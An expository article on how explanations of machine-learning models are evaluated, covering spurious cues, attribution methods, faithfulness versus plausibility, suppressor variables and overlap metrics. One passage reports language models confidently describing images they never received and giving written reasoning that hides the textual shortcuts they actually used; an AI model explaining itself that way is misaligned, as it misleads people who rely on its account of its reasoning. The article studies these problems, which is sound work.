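# Explanation faithfulness and model correctness when models rely on spurious cues

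## Explanations of model decisions and the problem of spurious cues

An explanation of a model's decision describes what in the input led the model to its output. People who build or audit machine-learning systems want explanations because a neural network computes its answer from millions or billions of numerical parameters, and reading them gives little idea of why the network classified one X-ray as "pneumonia" and another as "healthy". Researchers have proposed dozens of explanation methods, but how to judge them is much less settled. A good part of the difficulty comes from models that reach correct answers using irrelevant evidence.

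### Why test accuracy leaves the evidence unknown

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a document, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a score for each label. Developers train it on labelled examples, using an algorithm that adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of examples held back from training. High test accuracy shows that the classifier did more than memorise its training examples, but it doesn't show which part of the input produced the answers.

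Often several parts of an input could have led a model to its decision. The true signal is the part that bears on the correct answer for reasons that hold outside the dataset, such as a cloudy patch on a lung X-ray when the task is to detect pneumonia. A spurious cue, or shortcut, is a part that goes with the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital tag on a radiograph of a hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if it appears mainly on images from one age group, a model can use it to predict age. They add that deciding whether a cue is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

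The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that nothing in standard training stops a model from using spurious cues alone. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a "simplicity bias" that can even favour these cues. When several cues predict the label, neural networks tend to prefer the one that is easiest to fit, such as a watermark or a background texture.

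Test accuracy usually fails to reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue, because developers tend to make the test set by splitting a single collection, which leaves the same cue on both sides of the split. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, studied a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The word "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-back messages but 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would score 50%. A version trained without many of the accidental features scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the new pages.

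Medical models can also rely on spurious cues. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. The network reached an AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it) of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third. Sorting patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers resampled the data so that both systems had the same rate of pneumonia, the network performed almost equally well on images from the original systems (0.739) and the third (0.732).

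Testing on outside data will therefore reveal some flawed models, but not those whose spurious cue is also present in that data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their COVID-19 detectors used the way patients were positioned for the X-ray, a cue that carried over from one dataset to the other.

### Clever Hans and the wolf in the snow

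Researchers often call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), careful examination showed that the horse was responding to its questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two image classifiers with excellent test accuracy on a standard photograph collection. One recognised horses from the horse and rider, while the other relied mainly on a source tag in the lower left corner of the picture. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and nobody had noticed it when assembling the benchmark. Cutting the tag out considerably weakened the second classifier's "horse" output, and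 pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The more famous case is a wolf classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues made flawed on purpose. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then applied LIME, the explanation method their paper introduced. LIME divides an image into patches, greys out random subsets of them, and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more influence to variants closer to the original image. The weights of this linear model are the explanation, which highlighted the snow for a husky misclassified as a wolf.

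Twenty-seven graduate students with some training in machine learning looked at ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. After seeing the LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small. The students saw explanations only of a flawed classifier, so the experiment does not show what LIME would have marked in the same snowy photographs if the classifier had relied on the animal.

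### Silence in clinical speech recordings

*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) examines cues that nobody planted, in speech recordings used to develop detectors for depression, Parkinson's disease and dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by impaired muscle control. An earlier team had reported nearly 100% accuracy at detecting Alzheimer's disease from the silent stretches of one corpus, and Jouaiti and Ma wanted to know whether other corpora had the same problem. They trained the same type of classifier on full recordings, on the first second alone, and on the stretches in which a voice detector found no speech. If a classifier relies on symptoms in the voice, it should do far worse on the stretches without speech.

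The table gives their F1 scores (from 0 to 1, lowered by both missed cases and wrongly flagged ones) for one of the three ways they turned sound into numerical features. The stuttering corpus has no healthy speakers, so the task there was to identify where the recording took place.

| Corpus and task | First second | Full recording | Non-speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
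| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

TORGO gives the most striking result, but the corpus has only 15 speakers, with about three in the test set. The depression result is weaker evidence than it appears because roughly three quarters of the participants are not depressed, and labelling everyone healthy would score about 0.66. In MDVR-KCL, removing the speech did reduce performance.

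If a classifier succeeds on silence alone, the silence must carry information about the label. But these scores do not show whether a classifier trained on full recordings relies on that information, since it might use the silence, the voice, or both. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that their study neither identifies the precise cues nor shows that all of the performance comes from them.

Jouaiti and Ma looked for the cues in TORGO with Shapley values, a method from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is switched from a neutral value to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the features. Features that measure loudness had the highest values. Loudness could be a spurious cue because it depends on the microphone's position and the recording gain, but dysarthria also affects how loudly people speak. When Jouaiti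 and Ma equalised the volume, other features ranked highest, and a classifier trained on the non-speech stretches still scored 0.92, so the two groups of recordings differ in more than volume.

Newer and much larger models still have this problem. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. In one block of 452 questions, where the correct answer was always yes, a language model that received no image scored 91.8%, higher than every multimodal system that used the image. One medical model with full access to the images said yes every time it answered, in every block.

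### The main kinds of explanation

LIME and Shapley values both produce feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to one decision. For images, a coloured overlay called a saliency map or heatmap shows the scores.

The oldest family of explanation methods for neural networks uses gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and used its size, which measures how much the score would move if the pixel changed slightly, as the pixel's importance. The resulting maps look speckled, so *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

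Plain gradients have another weakness. Suppose an output climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method adds up the gradients of the model's output $F$ along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

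$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores $a_i$ then sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the full difference that the input made.

Grad-CAM produces a coarser picture, usually a smooth blob over one region. It weights each grid of activity in a late layer of an image network by the gradient of the class score, then adds the grids together. According to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, it became widely used to audit models in medical imaging.

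Other methods modify backpropagation, the procedure that carries derivatives from the output back to the input, layer by layer. Guided backpropagation discards negative values along the way, which produces sharp images. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse pictures, passes back shares of the output score instead of derivatives, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

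LIME and SHAP need no access to the model's internals, since they only vary the input and record the output. SHAP is a set of practical algorithms for computing Shapley values. Exact computation is infeasible for images because a 10,000-pixel image has 10,000! (10,000 factorial) pixel orderings to average over.

Explanations can take forms other than scores over the input. For text, a rationale is a set of input words that supposedly suffices for the decision. Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined through examples, such as stripes or a bone feature. Influence methods rank training examples by their effect on a given prediction.

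Language models can also explain their reasoning in sentences, which are the easiest kind of explanation to read but can be entirely unconnected to the input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 visual questions without providing the images. Across 20 categories of question, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four such models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without any image. Their written reasoning seldom mentioned the textual shortcuts that made this possible, and more often described an image that would support the chosen answer.

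### A heatmap on a hospital tag

Suppose a radiologist opens the heatmap for a pneumonia prediction and finds the brightest spot on the hospital's tag in the corner, away from the lungs. The model may be relying on the tag, in which case the heatmap is accurate but the model is flawed and needs fixing. Or the model may be relying on the lungs, and the explanation method has put the bright spot in the wrong place. The radiologist can't tell which is true from the heatmap alone.

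A heatmap may highlight a tag on an X-ray because the model relies on the tag or because of how the explanation method works. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than the other, so a pneumonia detector could have used the token as a cue. But white lettering on a dark film also has many black-and-white edges, and some explanation methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues warn that this multiplication can make such an edge appear in the map even if the gradients contain no edge.

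When Sundararajan and colleagues tried to evaluate attribution methods, no empirical test they could think of could separate the model's errors from the attribution method's errors. They turned to axioms instead, for example that a variable with no effect on the output must get a score of zero. The axioms rule out some methods but still allow more than one. Take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the first number with the entire output, while Shapley values split the credit equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. So two methods can give different attributions for the same model and input even when neither has malfunctioned.

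In practice, people often resolve the ambiguity by assumption. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, faults heatmap methods for highlighting surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts "that correlate with disease labels in training data", and treats this as a technical weakness of the methods. But a model is liable to learn cues that correlate with the label. If it relies on the staples, a heatmap that highlights them is faithful, meaning it accurately shows what the model used, even if it looks odd to a clinician.

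DeGrave and colleagues used a better test, editing the images to check what their heatmaps suggested. The heatmaps frequently highlighted laterality markers, the small labels that identify the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the COVID-positive and COVID-negative collections. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, which is good evidence that the models relied on the markers and that the heatmaps were right to highlight them.

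## Faithfulness, plausibility and model correctness told apart

A COVID-19 detector that relies on a laterality marker is faulty, but an accurate heatmap of that detector should highlight the marker. Many evaluations do not separate whether the model relies on the right evidence, whether the heatmap accurately shows what the model relies on, and whether the heatmap looks sensible to a doctor.

### Definitions

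*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps both terms and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

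"Reasoning process" is vague when applied to a network that only does arithmetic, and Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the field has no standard definition of faithfulness. A narrower definition works for feature attributions. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature changes the output. A faithful attribution gives high scores to the features the model relies on and low scores to the rest.

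Model correctness depends on the model and its task, not on how anyone explains the model. A model is flawed if it relies on a spurious cue and sound if it does not. This definition doesn't depend on test accuracy, because a model can give a correct output for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier correctly labelled most of the photographs that the students saw, but only by detecting snow. A sound model can also be wrong, for example when a pneumonia detector that relies only on lung tissue misses a faint infection.

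Evaluators who overlook this can test the wrong thing. An online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes that scoring explanations against a reference assumes that an accurate model uses the intended evidence. It cites a recommendation to score only examples where the model is both correct and confident. This filter removes ordinary mistakes, but it keeps examples where the model is confidently right because of a spurious cue, such as a wolf identified by the snow around it.

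### Four combinations

For the radiologist's pneumonia detector and its heatmap, there are four possibilities:

| | Map marks the lungs | Map marks the tag |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the lungs (sound)** | Faithful | Unfaithful: a false alarm |
| **Model relies on the tag (flawed)** | Unfaithful: hides the flaw | Faithful: exposes the flaw |

A radiologist will find any saliency map plausible if it highlights the lungs. Choosing the more plausible map therefore favours the faithful one when the model relies on the lungs, but the unfaithful one when the model relies on a spurious cue elsewhere in the image.

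The wolf classifier is the standard example of a flawed model with a faithful explanation. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that a person may think snow is a poor explanation, even though snow correctly shows how the classifier works. For a data scientist, a good explanation of a wrong decision should make it obvious that the model is bad.

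The language models that answered visual questions without receiving an image were flawed because they relied on textual shortcuts, and their explanations were unfaithful because the written reasoning rarely mentioned those shortcuts. A reader who saw only the reasoning would usually have had no reason to suspect a problem.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a largely sound model with a misleading explanation. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. Networks trained on the 80/20 version reached an AUC of 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks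 trained on the half-and-half version scored about 0.89 on every test set, so they had not learned to treat the watermark as a sign of "dog".

The researchers then applied five attribution methods to all the networks. Every method highlighted the watermark in every case, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been correlated with the label in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model.

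Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may be accurate even for the half-and-half networks, which might need to recognise it to discount it where it covers the animal. The researchers also dropped the sign of the scores, which could have shown part of the difference between the networks. But the maps they examined barely differed between networks that use the watermark as evidence and networks that do not, and anyone checking a model for shortcuts needs to tell the two apart.

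Building a model by hand makes it easier to be sure that the model is sound and its explanation faithful. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) set the weights of a small network so that one output rises with left-to-right movement and falls with right-to-left movement. Their adapted attribution method correctly showed the effect of the right-to-left movement, which standard attribution had missed.

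### Why human judgement should not decide faithfulness

Plausible explanations that have nothing to do with the model are easy to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. Its output will sound human but may not match how the model reached its decision. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge will act on it.

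Their guidelines ask researchers to state which property they are evaluating, and then rule out several kinds of evidence for faithfulness:

- People's opinions of an explanation's quality. If people already understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation.
- Reference explanations made by people. These record what a model should do, whereas an explanation method has to work on incorrect predictions too.
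- How well users perform with the explanation's help.
- A designer's claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Researchers once made this claim about attention weights, which show how strongly a network weights each word, and later work cast doubt on it.

The exclusion of user performance is the least obvious, and Jacovi and Goldberg defend it with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every explanation is false about what the model relied on.

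Experts make the same mistake informally. Mucsányi and colleagues call it confirmation bias, and find it in the paper that introduced integrated gradients. For a translation model, that paper reported that the German "und" was mostly attributed to "and", and said the results made intuitive sense. But a model could have used some other word, and the intuitive attribution would then be wrong. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, add that a model may use a real pattern that experts don't know about yet, and they would then reject a correct explanation.

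These arguments count against judging an explanation by looking at it, but not against designing an experiment in which the researchers know what the model can rely on.

Jacovi and Goldberg also note that many existing tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. But a snow detector and an animal detector will agree on any set of photographs where all the wolves stand in snow and none of the huskies do. A faithful method should explain these two models differently, so the assumption is safe only if "the same predictions" means the same predictions on all possible inputs, including wolves on grass.

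### Two notions of ground truth

To score an explanation as right or wrong, an evaluator needs something to compare it with. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two candidates. One is the set of features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data. The other is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship. They choose influence on the model, explicitly including cases where the model relies on spurious correlations, and measure it by intervention:

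$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same input with the component $S_j$, such as the tag on an X-ray, removed or altered. If removing the tag lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2, the tag's true importance for that image is 0.7. Removing something from a natural image means putting something else in its place, which can itself affect the output, so they use artificial data where clean removal is possible.

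Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, make a similar distinction but define the features that matter in the data statistically. One set contains the features that influence the model, and the other contains every feature statistically associated with the label. Association is a weaker condition than responsibility for the label, and a spurious cue such as a hospital tag meets it.

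| Feature | Bears on the answer outside the dataset | Associated with the label in the data | Influences the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity, in a sound model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital tag, in a flawed model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital tag, in a sound model | No | Yes | No |
| Suppressor variable | Not by itself | No | Yes |

To judge whether an explanation exposes a flaw, an evaluator has to compare it with the features that influence the model. An evaluator who instead uses the features responsible for the label will mark down an explanation that correctly shows the tag. Using the features statistically associated with the label doesn't help either, because the tag is among them whether or not the model relies on it.

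### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable has no statistical association with the label, but a model can use it to cancel noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation should not present such a feature as important. A method has their statistical association property if it gives non-zero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label.

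Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain the problem with two features. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $\eta$ is noise that has nothing to do with it:

$$x_1 = y + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

The model $f$ is perfect because it subtracts the noise. If the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, guessing the label from the sign of $x_1$ alone is right about 69% of the time, and no guess based on $x_2$ alone can do better than chance.

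Now take one case with $y = -1$ and $\eta = 3$, so that $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. The model correctly outputs $2 - 3 = -1$. Different methods give the following scores:

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the model's weights) | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero | 2 | −3 |
| Shapley values, interventional | 2 | −3 |
| Shapley values, conditional | −0.27 | −0.73 |
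| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

Interventional Shapley values fill in the unknown features independently of the known ones, while conditional Shapley values fill them in with values that typically accompany the known ones. The activation pattern is the covariance between each feature and the model's output over the whole dataset. It is zero for $x_2$ because $x_2$ and $y$ are independent.

Wilming and colleagues analysed a more general version of this problem and found that gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and both of these Shapley variants all give the suppressor some importance. The few methods that gave it none explicitly use the training data's statistics. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two-feature example and, as its title suggests, treats credit for a suppressor as a false positive.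 This differs from a false alarm about a cue the model ignores, because this model does use $x_2$.

If the noise had been 5 instead of 3, both features would have risen by 2 and the output would still be −1. Over the whole dataset, the output is independent of $x_2$. But changing only the recorded value of $x_2$ from 3 to 5 moves the output from −1 to −3. Haufe and colleagues say that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. They also object that common faithfulness tests, which measure the drop in performance when a feature is removed, will give high scores to any method that highlights $x_2$.

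Martin and Haufe (2026) use a medical example in *cc-Shapley* to show why they think misreading an accurate attribution is dangerous. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified model, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Before the test, 15% of patients have diabetes. If a patient has eaten 60 units of carbohydrate, a reading of 129 is midway between the 109 expected of a healthy patient and the 149 expected of a diabetic one, so the probability of diabetes stays at 15%. After 110 units, 129 is the expected reading for a healthy patient, and the probability falls below 0.01%. An attribution method will therefore show that a large breakfast counts against diabetes. This is accurate about the prediction, but a reader could take it to mean that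 carbohydrates protect against the disease.

The same thing can happen with a sensitive attribute. If a marker for some disease has a different normal level in men and women, a good model will correct for sex even when the disease is equally common in both. A clinician who sees "sex" in the explanation may conclude that sex affects the risk. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute either to exploit it or to remove its influence from another feature, and readers can't tell which from the weight alone.

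### What the explanation is for

Whether $x_2$ belongs in the explanation depends on what the reader wants to learn. An engineer who wants to know what the model relies on needs it included. If the sensor for $x_2$ breaks and always reads zero, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 69%, and an engineer given an explanation that assigned $x_2$ no importance would not have expected the drop. A scientist looking for causes of a disease would find $x_2$ a distraction.

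*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar choice between interventional Shapley values and conditional ones, which the paper calls "observational". The researchers trained a model to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants change the features that each method ranked highest. Changing the features ranked highest by interventional values reduced the predicted risk far more, because this method credits only features that the model uses. In a second test, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking by conditional values recovered more of those 40 genes, because conditional values spread credit among correlated features.

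This spreading of credit is a serious drawback for finding shortcuts. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and the conditional values still credited body mass index because it correlates with features the model did have. In the same way, they could credit a hospital tag that a sound model ignores. Specialists still disagree about whether to use conditional or interventional values in general. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional ones for risk management, because interventional values test the model on combinations of features that never occur. Chen and colleagues think being true to the model is best for most applications, where the goal is to explain the model itself.

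The statistical association property also has a problem, because it excludes features that predict the label only in combination. Suppose the label is the product of two independent coin flips, each scored +1 or −1. Neither flip is associated with the label by itself, but together they determine it. A method that satisfied the property would have to give both flips zero importance. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough, and propose using knowledge of what causes what in the data.

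Haufe and colleagues are right that an attribution doesn't reveal a feature's role, and that people routinely assume it does. This is a reason to add a second check rather than leave the feature out. Once a faithful explanation shows that a model relies on sex or on the hospital tag, the auditor can test whether that feature is associated with the label in the training data. If it isn't, it may be a suppressor, and it doesn't fit the definition of a spurious cue. If it is, someone who knows the field has to decide whether the association is meaningful.

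### A mark that is missing

A model can rely on a tag by treating its absence as evidence. If most pneumonia cases in the training data carry a tag, the model gives an X-ray without one a lower pneumonia score. The definition of reliance covers this, since pasting in a tag would change the output. This kind of reliance is harder to show with a heatmap, because an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight.

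Hesse and colleagues define such an "encoded absence" by intervention. A unit in a network encodes the absence of something if adding that thing lowers the unit's activation. They argue that ordinary attribution will usually miss it, because people normally explain the output "healthy" using images that the model calls healthy, where the tag is missing. They propose computing the attribution for "healthy" on images from other classes, where the tag is present and should receive a negative score if the method keeps the sign. Many methods don't keep it. Attribution scores are also noisy, so a negative score doesn't prove an encoded absence.

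In the watermark experiment, a missing watermark was as informative as a present one for networks trained on the 80/20 data, because it pointed to "cat". Yet on images without a watermark, the heatmaps assigned only about average importance to the empty area where it would have been. Such a heatmap can be accurate about everything in the picture and still omit part of the reason for the decision.

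### A cue that matters only sometimes

The source tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in Lapuschkin and colleagues' photographs, so the classifier had to use something else on the rest. A faithful explanation of its prediction for an untagged picture might well highlight the horse. The model is still flawed, because it relies on a spurious cue whenever the tag is present.

Faithfulness can therefore be a property of a single explanation, while soundness concerns the model's behaviour over all possible inputs. A reassuring explanation, even a perfectly faithful one, is evidence of sound behaviour on one input only. The formula that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use suits this situation because it defines the correct explanation for each input separately. Many earlier benchmarks for tabular data fixed one set of important features for the whole dataset, which would count an explanation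 as wrong for omitting a cue that played no part in the decision being explained.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, partly because any explanation simplifies the model and so will fail on some inputs. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. For a model that occasionally relies on a shortcut, the region to examine is the inputs that contain the cue. A method could be accurate on the four-fifths of horse pictures without a tag, fail on the rest, and still have a high average score.

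## Scoring explanations by overlap with the expected evidence

Researchers who propose a new attribution method often score it by comparing its heatmaps with a region that people marked in advance, such as the outline of the dog in a photograph labelled "dog". The method scores well if the bright areas fall inside the outline. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) describes this as one of the predominant evaluations. It also takes little work, because photograph collections such as ImageNet already include boxes around the objects.

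### The overlap metrics

Call the expected region $M$, and let $E_i$ be the score that the heatmap gives to pixel $i$, with negative scores set to zero. The simplest metric, the pointing game, uses only the brightest pixel:

$$\text{PG} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max_i E_i \in M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The average over many images, or hit rate, is the share of images on which the brightest pixel falls inside the region.

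Intersection over union (IoU) takes in the whole bright area. The evaluator picks a threshold, keeps the set $S$ of pixels that score above it, and divides the area that $S$ and $M$ share by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap M|}{|S \cup M|}$$

An IoU of 1 means that the two areas are identical, and 0 means that they don't overlap. Kim and colleagues note that evaluators commonly accept a map as correct if its IoU is above 0.5.

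Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, use two metrics that need no threshold. Mass accuracy is the share of the total score that lies inside the region. Rank accuracy takes the $k$ highest-scoring pixels, where $k$ is the number of pixels in the region, and gives the share of them that lie inside it:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} E_i}{\sum_i E_i}, \qquad \text{rank} = \frac{|\,\text{top-}k \cap M\,|}{k}, \quad k = |M|$$

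These metrics can disagree about the same map. Suppose a network recognises a dog by its ears, and the heatmap highlights only the ears. The map gets a perfect score in the pointing game but a low IoU, because it omits the rest of the dog. A map that covers the whole dog but has one very bright pixel in the grass gets a high IoU but scores zero in the pointing game. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan report both metrics in *Explanation Alignment* for this reason. Scores can also depend on the size of the region. If the dog fills 40% of the photograph, a uniformly grey map has a mass accuracy of 0.40.

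For text, the expected region is the set of words annotators highlighted. Token-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the explanation's words that the annotators also chose) and recall (the share of the annotators' words the explanation includes). If the explanation and the annotators each highlight four words and have three in common, token-F1 is 0.75 and the IoU is 0.6. IoU-F1 counts an explanation as a match only if its IoU reaches a threshold such as 0.5. When the explanation gives every word a score, evaluators can use the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how consistently the annotators' words rank above the others.

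Evaluators also apply IoU to graphs, under the name Jaccard index. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Some evaluators instead report an AUC, which is the probability that a random edge inside the expected region scores higher than a random edge outside it. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, warn that AUC makes explanation methods look better than they are, because most edges are irrelevant and easy to rank low. For one method and one type of node, the AUC was 0.98, while the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.51.

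### The inference from overlap to faithfulness

To read any of these scores as a measure of faithfulness, an evaluator has to reason roughly as follows:

1. People know which part of the input bears on the correct answer, and they have marked it.
2. The model bases its output on that part.
3. A faithful explanation will therefore highlight that part, so overlap with it measures faithfulness.

The first premise usually holds for everyday photographs, since people can find the dog. The second premise is about the model, and it is false for any model that relies mainly on a spurious cue outside the marked region. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that detects baseball bats. People expect it to use the bat, but it may have learned to predict "bat" whenever it detects a hitter and a glove. An accurate map of that network would highlight the hitter and the glove and get a low score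 because it misses the bat.

High test accuracy can't establish the second premise, as the newsgroup classifier showed. Kim and colleagues conclude that the usual tests confound the explanation's correctness with the model's. They add that one of the main reasons to use saliency maps is to find where a model departs from human expectations, and the test is least reliable in those cases. To address this, they built a benchmark of synthetic images in which they control what the model uses.

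In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) uses the term "blame problem" for cases where an explanation scores badly and the evaluator cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

### A model that relies mostly on a corner patch

In a 10 by 10 pixel image, an object covers 20 pixels and a patch in one corner covers another 20. A flawed model relies mostly on the patch, so removing the patch lowers its output by 90%, while removing the object lowers it by 10%. A faithful heatmap puts 90% of its total score on the patch and 10% on the object, spread evenly within each. A false heatmap swaps these shares. The evaluator expects the heatmap to highlight the object.

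| Metric | Faithful map | False map |
|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Rank accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Pointing game | 0 | 1 |
| IoU, threshold at half the maximum score | 0 | 1 |

Every metric scores the false map higher than the faithful one. The size of the gap depends on details unrelated to faithfulness, such as how many pixels the patch covers. If it covered only 5, the faithful map's rank accuracy would rise to 0.75, because 15 of the object's pixels would fill the remaining places in the top 20.

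If the benchmark also includes a sound model that relies on the object alone, a faithful method has a mass accuracy of 1.00 on that model and 0.10 on the flawed one, for an average of 0.55. A method that ignores the model and always puts 0.90 of the score on the object averages 0.90, so anyone choosing by this benchmark would pick it even though it cannot distinguish the two models.

Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that even an edge detector, which contains no information about the model, would do well in the pointing game.

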